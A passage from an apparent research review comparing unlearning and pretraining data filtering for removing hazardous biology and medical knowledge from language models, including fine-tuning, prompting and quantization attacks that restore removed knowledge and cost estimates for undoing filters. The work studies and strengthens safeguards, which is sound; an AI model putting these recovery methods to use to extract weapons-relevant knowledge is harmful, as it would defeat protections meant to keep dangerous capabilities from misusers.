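| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

After circuit breaking, tampering raised the model's score by 40 points, almost to its original level, while prompting raised it by two. A developer who tested only with prompts might wrongly conclude that the model's biology knowledge was gone.

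In Che and colleagues' tests on Llama, a single fine-tuning update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One update could hardly teach a model that much biology, so most of the gain must come from knowledge it already had. Che and colleagues had no version of Llama trained without the biology, so they could not measure how fast such a model would learn it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the closest to such a control at this size.

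Researchers designed RepNoise and TAR to withstand fine-tuning. RepNoise did not withstand it here, and Deeb and Roger also recovered facts from a RepNoise model after trying a wider range of training settings. TAR did withstand it, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its score by more than 10 points, but its output was often not fluent, so its tamper resistance is of little use.

Leftover knowledge also matters for closed-weight models, because a prompt may bring it out. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned models, and fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. It did so on 60 when the UK AI Security Institute used its own private prompt attacks. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract.

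Unlearned knowledge can come back without any training. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, restored much of the unlearned content. The rounding had erased the small changes that unlearning made to the weights.

### Measuring what is left

Song and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge in 398 public models that had unlearned invented authors from TOFU. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the name, and used only those where the model's answer did not give it either. For each one, they estimated from the activations in the middle of the network which words the later layers would produce. They counted the author as accessible if part of the name was among the top ten words.

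Let $A(\theta)$ be the share of these questions on which the author was accessible. Song and colleagues compare the unlearned model $\theta$ with the original $\theta_0$ and with $\theta_g$, a model trained without the forgotten authors:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{A(\theta) - A(\theta_g)}{A(\theta_0) - A(\theta_g)}.$$

A score of 0 means no more access than a model that was never trained on the authors, and 1 means as much as the original. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than $\theta_g$. Results varied widely by method. Training the model to say "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, which fits Krishnan and colleagues' finding that it removes almost nothing. RMU's median was 0.88, while NPO's was 0.00. NPO's result is encouraging, but the models had learned about these authors in fine-tuning, so NPO may do worse on a domain learned in pretraining.

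The score also helped predict relearning. Song and colleagues fine-tuned some of the models on one set of forgotten authors and tested them on others. To separate revived knowledge from new learning, they gave $\theta_g$ the same fine-tuning and subtracted its gains. Models with higher scores recovered faster and more fully, although the score could not predict which facts would return.

In Yong and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, leftover knowledge did not always lead to fast relearning. They fine-tuned each network on five pictures from the forgotten class and counted the passes through those pictures needed to reach 90% accuracy on that class. Seven of ten retrained networks reached 90%, in 44 to 48 passes. Networks unlearned with the SSD method took 25 to 35. Those unlearned with another method, Amnesiac, never reached 90% in three runs, even though a new final layer could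 still identify 74.7% of the forgotten pictures.

Song and colleagues tried to complete the unlearning by also training the model to lower its internal access score. The score fell, but fine-tuning then brought back more of the knowledge than it did without this extra step. The training had hidden the knowledge from the measurement but left it in the weights.

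## What does leaving the data out before pretraining achieve?

A model that never trained on the target domain has little hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover, so it resists fine-tuning attacks for far longer than an unlearned model. Most of the evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on filtered text and attacked both these models and others protected by circuit breaking. Filtering did not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt, and it seems to work better for facts than for behaviour such as toxicity.

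### Building the filter and the models

The filter begins with a blocklist of technical terms. To build it, O'Brien and colleagues used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to extract specialised keywords from 15,231 papers in the WMDP biology forget set and then check each keyword for relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The final list is broad, ranging from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".

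Documents with two or more listed terms can then go to a classifier, a small language model (ModernBERT-Large) fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in other forms. The classifier's training data therefore also included versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, along with web pages labelled by Llama. Because the classifier reads only the documents the blocklist flags, the whole filter uses less than 1% of the compute for training.

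All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The first phase used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the second used 50 billion that included extra academic and instructional text. The strict filter used only the blocklist in both phases and removed 8.42% of documents from the first. The lighter filter worked the same way in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, which roughly halved the share of documents removed there. It replaced the removed documents with others that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. The filtered models trained on some text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

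### Scores before any attack

The table gives percentage scores for the unfiltered model and the two filtered ones. On both WMDP tests, a lower score is better, and guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Lighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, robust multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, each answer scored on its own | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, general exam questions | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
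| PIQA, physical common sense | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag, continuing everyday scenes | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

The strict filter reduced the model's score to chance when the list of options was hidden. With the options shown, both filtered models stayed nine or ten points above chance. Some of that margin probably still comes from guessing, because the robust set leaves out only the questions that were easiest to guess. Unfamiliarity with exams does not explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and lightly filtered models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and each gained only about two points on the robust set.

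Filtering mostly preserved general ability. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the lighter filter barely lowered it. With the lighter filter, the average over the four general tests was 1.8 points higher, with nearly all of the gain coming from LAMBADA. That gain may well be noise, because the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47.1% in one of the paper's tables and 51.9% in another.

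Filtering another domain might go less smoothly, for two reasons. First, the separate biology test covers only high-school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the target, but collateral loss is most likely in subjects that close to it. Second, they built the blocklist from the forget set, which includes some of the question writers' own sources. A developer filtering a real domain would not have that advantage.

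### Resistance to fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the model's activations during training to draw out the unwanted knowledge. They did not test TAR because it takes a lot of compute to run and damages the model's fluency.

The 10,000-step attack made two passes through the WMDP biology forget set. Two runs changed all the weights, and two used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues compare ran for 3,000 steps, with one example per step.

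Circuit breaking failed early in the attack, and the model's biology scores returned to about the level of the unfiltered model. The filtered models also learned from the papers, but their scores ended clearly below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage over circuit breaking at more than a factor of ten. They describe the result as tamper resistance rather than robustness because they expect the model would eventually learn the subject from enough good data.

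They then repeated the attack with ordinary Wikipedia text in place of the biology papers. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. This is strong evidence that circuit breaking had left the knowledge in the weights, because if the Wikipedia text had been teaching biology, the filtered models should have improved too. Someone who fine-tunes a circuit-broken model for an innocent purpose could therefore restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

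But the filter adds little to an attacker's costs. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these 10,000-step runs would cost about $50 in rented computing, assuming the attacker already has the data, and concludes that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. That may be too low, because the filtered models had not fully caught up when the attack ended, but even several times that amount would deter few people.

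The protection depends largely on how hard the data are to get. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable data could be the main obstacle for an attacker, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But that figure includes writing and checking the exam questions, which an attacker does not need, and the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public biomedical database. The argument is stronger for knowledge that is unpublished or hard to recognise without expert help.

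Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the omitted sequences, most of which are public. Such models learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, much as a text model predicts words. Fine-tuning with only $47 to $79 of computing was enough for even the largest model, with three billion parameters, to match an unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences. Protein models differ a good deal from text models, but the result suggests that filtering alone is not enough when anyone can download the missing data.

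### Prompts and supplied text

Filtering did better than circuit breaking on some tests and worse on others. Before any attack, circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave slightly lower scores when the model could not see the options. Circuit breaking also better resisted prompts that contained 16 solved example questions. Filtering was better on average against prompts that began with a string O'Brien and colleagues had optimised by computer to draw out correct answers.

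O'Brien and colleagues also tried altering the filtered models' activations as the models read the prompt. This raised multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount but did not work when the answer options were hidden. They suspect that the altered activations made the models better at taking multiple-choice tests, rather than revealing any knowledge of biology.

A larger weakness is that a filtered model can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Many current systems can search the web, so a filtered model could find the missing facts without being retrained.

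How much this matters depends on what the user lacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model. That limits the harm if the user only needs help finding a fact. It is less reassuring if the user can find the right paper but can't understand it, because the model may be able to explain it.

Circuit breaking interferes with a model's ability to use information in its prompt, because it scrambles the model's activations whenever the text turns to the unwanted topic. Filtered models with circuit breaking added mostly failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer. They also resisted attacks using example questions or altered activations better than models with filtering alone did. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed. The combination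 is therefore most useful for a closed-weight model, whose users cannot fine-tune it freely. The developer of such a model could also make the weakness useful by giving trusted scientists access to a database of the missing material.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude rewrite the forget-set papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert would miss and one with obvious nonsense, and added the rewritten papers to the last phase of training. This slowed relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions but often raised the models' scores on the other tests. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

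### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has a weaker record against toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before pretraining, one by Maini and colleagues and one by Li and colleagues (not the Li of the WMDP team). After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both studies suggest that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

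O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well.

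One hypothesis is that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts that come from a small part of the training data. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. The hypothesis makes sense because a few examples in a prompt can show a model how to be rude but cannot supply thousands of facts about viruses. The evidence is thin, though, because the biology and toxicity experiments also used models of different sizes, different attacks and different tests, and those differences could also explain the results.

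The hypothesis also applies less clearly to broad domains. Medicine consists largely of facts, but they are spread across many kinds of text, including fiction, news and personal advice. A language such as Korean is closer to a skill than to a set of facts. If filtering works because the knowledge comes from only a few documents, filtering should become harder as the target domain spreads across the corpus.

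### Anthropic's experiment

The AI company Anthropic has tested filtering on a wider set of weapons topics. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score every document in the corpus and removed those that scored above a chosen threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The filtered data came from a larger initial pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of examples.

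The researchers had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered WMDP questions to produce harmful examples and ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. They compared six classifiers using F1, a score that combines how much of the harmful text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is actually harmful, where 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the smaller model for the main scan.

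Adding Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the generated ones, and that written instructions capture harm less well than labelled examples do. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training a model on the filtered corpus, not by the filter's score on generated documents.

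With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33.$$

They found no significant drop on MMLU, chemistry and biology questions, mathematics, code or prose. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter lowered accuracy on the full set of WMDP biology questions from 52.8% to 39.9%. On the same scale, which counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, that is a reduction of about 46%.

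The Anthropic result is encouraging about collateral loss but gives little evidence of how much hazardous knowledge filtering can remove. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so its score had little room to fall. Chen and colleagues also leave fine-tuning attacks to future work and do not disclose the models' sizes or how much text the filter removed.

Other companies have published even less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details private because of competition and copyright worries.

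### What a larger target costs

Filtering a larger domain means losing more text, and some of that text will be harmless. Let $s$ be the share of documents that belong to the target, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. The filter then removes a share of the corpus equal to

$$q = r s + f(1 - s).$$

When the target is narrow, most of the text a filter removes can be harmless. The target's share of O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus is unknown, but suppose it was 1% of documents. Their blocklist caught about 98% of target documents in tests, so these would account for about one percentage point of the 8.42% removed, and the other seven or so points would be harmless text.

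A larger target increases $s$ and probably increases $f$ too, because more harmless text shares its vocabulary. Even with the classifier, the lighter filter removed a news story about oil prices that mentioned a new Covid variant and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. If the target were all of medicine, the filter would flag many more harmless documents. A developer could raise the threshold to keep them, but the filter would then miss more of the target. Filtering individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford do, would preserve the harmless parts of a mixed document.

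Chen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied their threshold. Filtering too aggressively mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. Post-hoc unlearning also puts neighbouring fields most at risk, but it does so by disrupting what the model already knows, whereas filtering removes text the model could have learned from.

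O'Brien and colleagues could discard a lot of harmless text because they had plenty to replace it with. They were surprised by how little harm discarding it did, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems right for a narrow topic in a large web corpus, but it is less convincing for a domain such as medicine, where similar replacement text would have to be close to medicine without containing any medical content.

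O'Brien and colleagues could also have filtered far more selectively. Their lighter filter removed any flagged document that the classifier gave at least about a 1% chance of belonging to the target. They trained another model using a 50% cut-off in both phases, which removed only 0.94% of documents from the main corpus. They released this model but did not report its test scores, which would have helped show how much of the 8.42% they needed to remove.

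Maiwald and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of how the size of the removed domain affects the result. They kept the protein model and the amount of training fixed and varied how many viral proteins they left out. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries made the damage to predictions about viral proteins about 1.6 times as large. Predictions about other proteins were almost the same as in an unfiltered model.

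This suggests that a larger target need not cause more collateral loss if the filter can identify it accurately. But proteins are a favourable case. Public databases list which organism each protein comes from, so few labels are wrong, and the models evidently learned about other proteins without viral ones. Text about medicine has no such labels and overlaps with many other subjects. Even 4.8% of entries is a small target compared with the Korean half of Lee and colleagues' corpus.

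When Maiwald and colleagues filtered only some families of viruses out of the protein model's training data, the damage was mostly limited to those families, and the model still learned about the rest. A developer who wants to filter out a broad domain therefore has to find nearly all of the text that teaches it. Post-hoc unlearning, by contrast, can spread from a small sample to related knowledge, whether or not the developer wants it to.

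## Does filtering gain on unlearning as models get larger?

In the most direct comparison across model sizes, Rathi and Radford found that filtering gained on unlearning as models grew, but the size of the gain depended on the kind of filter. Removing individual medical tokens from the training text became much harder to undo than unlearning. Removing whole documents was only slightly harder to undo than unlearning, even at the largest size. That model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and studies that measure recovery differently disagree widely about how durable filtering is.

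### Removing tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because models this small know too little about real weapons for a test to detect any loss of that knowledge. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not epidemiology, mental illness or pregnancy.

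They compared three kinds of filter. Document filtering drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. Loss masking keeps all the documents but does not train the model to predict their medical tokens. If $m_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the training loss for a document becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_t (1 - m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The medical tokens remain in the model's context, so it may still learn something from them. Token removal uses the same loss but also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input but leaves gaps in the text.

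The argument for filtering tokens is that medical content is scattered across the corpus. Only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, according to the token classifier. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

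To test this, Rathi and Radford trained a series of 521-million-parameter models, filtering out between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When token and document filters reduced the models' performance on medicine equally, the token filter reduced performance on biology less. In classifier terms, the token filter had higher precision at equal recall, meaning that more of what it removed was medical when both filters caught the same share of medical text.

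Labelling tokens takes more work than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They had Claude pick out the medical features, of which there were about 600. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and used it to label the corpus.

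### Effective-compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measure how much medicine a filtered model has lost by asking how little compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. They plot the loss of unfiltered models on medical text against the compute used to train them. Then they take a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$, find its loss on that curve and read off the corresponding compute, $C_b$. The effective-compute slowdown is

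$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and around 30 for document filtering.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. The larger models also trained on proportionally more tokens, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million.

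That is well below 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the main experiments, so the 7,000 figure may come from extrapolating the curve. The paper also lists a model with 13 million parameters, and if the curve includes it, no extrapolation was needed. Either way, the exact figure is less reliable than the finding of a large gap between the two kinds of filter.

Both slowdowns grew with model size. Suppose that the loss on medical text is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the slowdown gives

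$$S = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

As compute increased, the filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than the unfiltered ones, so $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$ and $S$ kept rising. The gap widened because the unfiltered models kept learning more medicine.

Maiwald and colleagues saw the same pattern in protein models. They scored models on how well their predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with the real effects, with a maximum score of 1. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23.

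Loss on medical text could overstate how well filtering works, since the filters directly change which tokens the model learns to predict. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on medical exam questions. Both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance on two of the three tests. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects.

Answers to ordinary health questions also got much worse, especially with token filtering. One model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. The size of the drop in correctness is uncertain because the paper reports it as tenfold in one place and up to twentyfold in another.

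The 7,000-fold slowdown describes a model that keeps training on filtered data. An attacker would supply the missing text, so the figure does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute.

### Fine-tuning the medicine back in

Rathi and Radford tested tamper resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed until its loss on such papers matched the unfiltered model's. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that loss in the fewest steps. They also applied RMU to unfiltered models and attacked them the same way.

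At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to recover. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as many as the RMU model, and the model with token removal needed 13 times as many. The last gap is probably so large because the token-removal model's training data contained almost no medical words, even as context.

RMU looked like the strongest method by far before the attack, but most of its effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Its loss on medical text had been 10.73, about three times that of token removal and close to the roughly 11.5 that a model would score by giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

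The comparison may be somewhat unfair to unlearning. RMU was the only unlearning method tested, and its retain set came from Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old books. The task was therefore only to separate medical papers from such books, which is a poor match for the goal of keeping biology. A better retain set or another method could plausibly eliminate document filtering's 1.5-fold lead, though eliminating a 13-fold lead would be harder.

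Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. Rathi and Radford measured the compute each attack needed as a share of pretraining compute. This share fell for every method as models grew, but it fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method. So larger models also relearned filtered knowledge with proportionally less data, and filtering gained on unlearning only because unlearning weakened faster.

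The word "proportionally" matters here, because the larger models had also trained on more text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, rebuilt the medicine experiment and reported the number of PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss:

| Parameters | After document filtering | After token removal |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 |
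| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 |

The amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell only slightly, while the pretraining corpus grew about ninefold. As a share of pretraining, the text needed fell roughly 12-fold. Token removal resisted the attack better, but the rise at the largest size is hard to interpret because Glarou and Jaggi also increased the share of tokens filtered there, from 15% to 20%.

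They applied RMU only to models that were already filtered, so their experiment is not a second test of filtering against unlearning. RMU increased the number of tokens needed by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, with little change across model sizes. They mainly study a method that also trains against the removed text, and this method resisted fine-tuning far better than any of the others.

Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in their protein models, where larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover. They had expected larger models to need less data. The larger models improved faster with each fine-tuning step, but they also had more performance to recover.

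All the protein models trained on the same number of tokens, which probably explains part of the disagreement with Rathi and Radford. The trend is also less clear for the largest models. Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations) for the model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 exaFLOPs for the one with three billion. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token, so the two may have needed a similar number of tokens.

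### How the choice of measure changes the result

A hundred thousand tokens of text were enough to undo document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, yet O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens without fully restoring the missing knowledge. The two studies differ in model size and subject, but their different definitions of recovery probably matter more.

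| Study | Parameters | Measure of recovery | Unlearned model | Document-filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on biology questions | Recovered early in the attack | Not fully recovered after 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Loss on PubMed papers | 1.5 times fewer tokens than the filtered model | 1.5 times more tokens than the unlearned model |
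| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed papers | Not tested without filtering | 100,000 tokens |

O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which a model can usually answer only if it has learned the particular fact. Training on one influenza paper helps little with a question about another virus. The two medicine studies instead averaged the model's prediction error over every token in a set of papers. Most of those tokens are ordinary words, statistics and stock phrases that recur across papers, so a model can lower its average loss a lot without learning much medicine.

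Using the unfiltered models' loss as the target probably made recovery even easier. These models had trained on educational web pages, so they had probably seen few texts written like medical papers. A filtered model that trained on PubMed could learn the style of the papers and so match an unfiltered model's loss while knowing less medicine.

Recovery took much more text in a study that measured it by loss but avoided this mismatch. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and filtered out the biology articles. The unfiltered model was trained on those articles, so the filtered models could not match its loss just by learning their style.

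A model unlearned with RMU returned to the unfiltered model's loss after training on 13 million tokens of biology. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science as well needed 92 million. The narrower filter had removed about 137 million tokens of biology, or 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, so undoing it took more than 60% as many tokens as it had removed. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, undoing the filter took about one token for every 41,000 removed.

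The strength of the attacks also differed. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.00002, while the fastest attacks in Rathi and Radford's experiments used rates between 0.0003 and 0.001. Larger models usually need lower rates, so the rates are not directly comparable, but O'Brien and colleagues might have restored the biology sooner if they had searched for the best rate.

Scores on factual questions seem more useful than average loss for judging misuse, because an attacker needs correct facts from the model rather than text in the style of a journal. But small models score so close to chance on many exams that loss may be the only measure sensitive enough to show a difference. Anyone claiming that filtering is many times more durable than unlearning therefore needs to state which measure and test text they used.

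### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer may still want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of making up answers. Rathi and Radford note that pretraining on less toxic text can make it harder to train a model to handle toxic requests well. To test whether filtering out medical text causes a similar problem, they trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

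The token-removal model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with almost no increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model largely failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only has to detect unfamiliar words. Toxicity gives no such signal, since insults often consist of words that are common in harmless training text. Document filtering also leaves many medical words in the documents it keeps, which may be why the document-filtered model did worse.

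If this explanation is right, the model can recognise the missing domain but cannot distinguish the topics within it. In a separate test on small models, token filtering made it harder to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted a model to treat those two topics differently would have trouble training it to do so. The refusal test also used only straightforward questions, so it does not show that the refusals would survive attempts to get around them.

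### Label noise

Labelling mistakes quickly reduce the benefit of filtering. Rathi and Radford started with a token classifier that disagreed with its reference labels on about 11% of tokens, then flipped more labels at random and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The first added errors sharply reduced the slowdown, while further errors had less effect.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, so that it catches nearly all of the target text but also a larger amount of harmless text. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models could learn most of what they needed from the remaining text. But heavier filtering raised the loss on other subjects at every model size, so this approach works best for a developer with plenty of compute and data.

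Random errors are also easier to study than realistic ones. A real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text. If it failed to recognise medical advice in online forums, for example, a model could learn much medicine from forums even if the classifier's overall error rate was low.

Token classifiers can learn from rough labels. When Rathi and Radford labelled whole documents or sentences and gave every token inside the same label, the resulting filter was only slightly worse. They also trained larger classifiers on labels produced by weaker ones. The larger token classifier outperformed the one that had supplied its labels, but the larger document classifier did worse than its labeller. Learning from rough labels could help in fields where experts cannot mark thousands of texts word by word.

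### Beyond 1.8 billion parameters

Label errors could become more serious at larger scales. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. They infer that larger models need more accurate filters. The analogy is imperfect, because attackers design poisoned documents to have a strong effect and most virology papers are not designed that way. But larger models usually train on more text, so a filter that misses a fixed percentage of the target material will let more of it through.

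In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown kept growing up to 1.8 billion parameters despite the classifier's errors, but that is still far below the size of frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from information in its prompt, and call for experiments above seven billion parameters.

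According to Maiwald and colleagues, a larger 2026 study by Roland and colleagues also found that filtering had a greater effect as language models grew from 50 million to five billion parameters. That supports the finding that larger models lose more from filtering, but it does not show that the loss becomes harder to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues did test fine-tuning, at 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained models of only one size.

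The length of training could matter as well as model size. Rathi and Radford trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 80. In Maiwald and colleagues' 650-million-parameter protein model, the damage from filtering was still growing when training ended. Longer training might therefore strengthen the effect of filtering in language models too, although it would also give the model more chances to learn from any target text the filter missed.

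## Can pretraining do more than leave the data out?

In small models, pretraining can do more than leave the data out. Selective gradient masking trains on the target data but steers what the model learns from them into a small set of weights, which the developer then deletes. It removes more than filtering does when many target documents are unlabeled. DETER filters the corpus, then uses some of the removed documents to train the model against the subject, which makes the removal harder to undo than with filtering alone. Published tests of both methods only go up to about one billion parameters, and no experiment compares the two.

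### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

Each training step computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the prediction error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed blocking parts of the gradient depending on the training text. The whole network still makes the prediction, but only the weights whose gradients aren't blocked are updated. To remove a subject, they added neurons to a model, trained it so that text on that subject mostly updated those neurons, and then deleted the added neurons.

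Gradient routing was first tested on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 target stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the hardest to undo, and gradient routing resisted fine-tuning no better than RMU after correcting for its damage to the rest of the model. That damage grew in proportion to the amount of text routed, so the method may work poorly for large targets.

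Cloud and colleagues attribute the success with unlabelled stories to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled stories first builds useful features in the spare neurons. Those neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled story on the same subject, so they help to predict it. That leaves less error to correct, so the other weights learn less about the subject.

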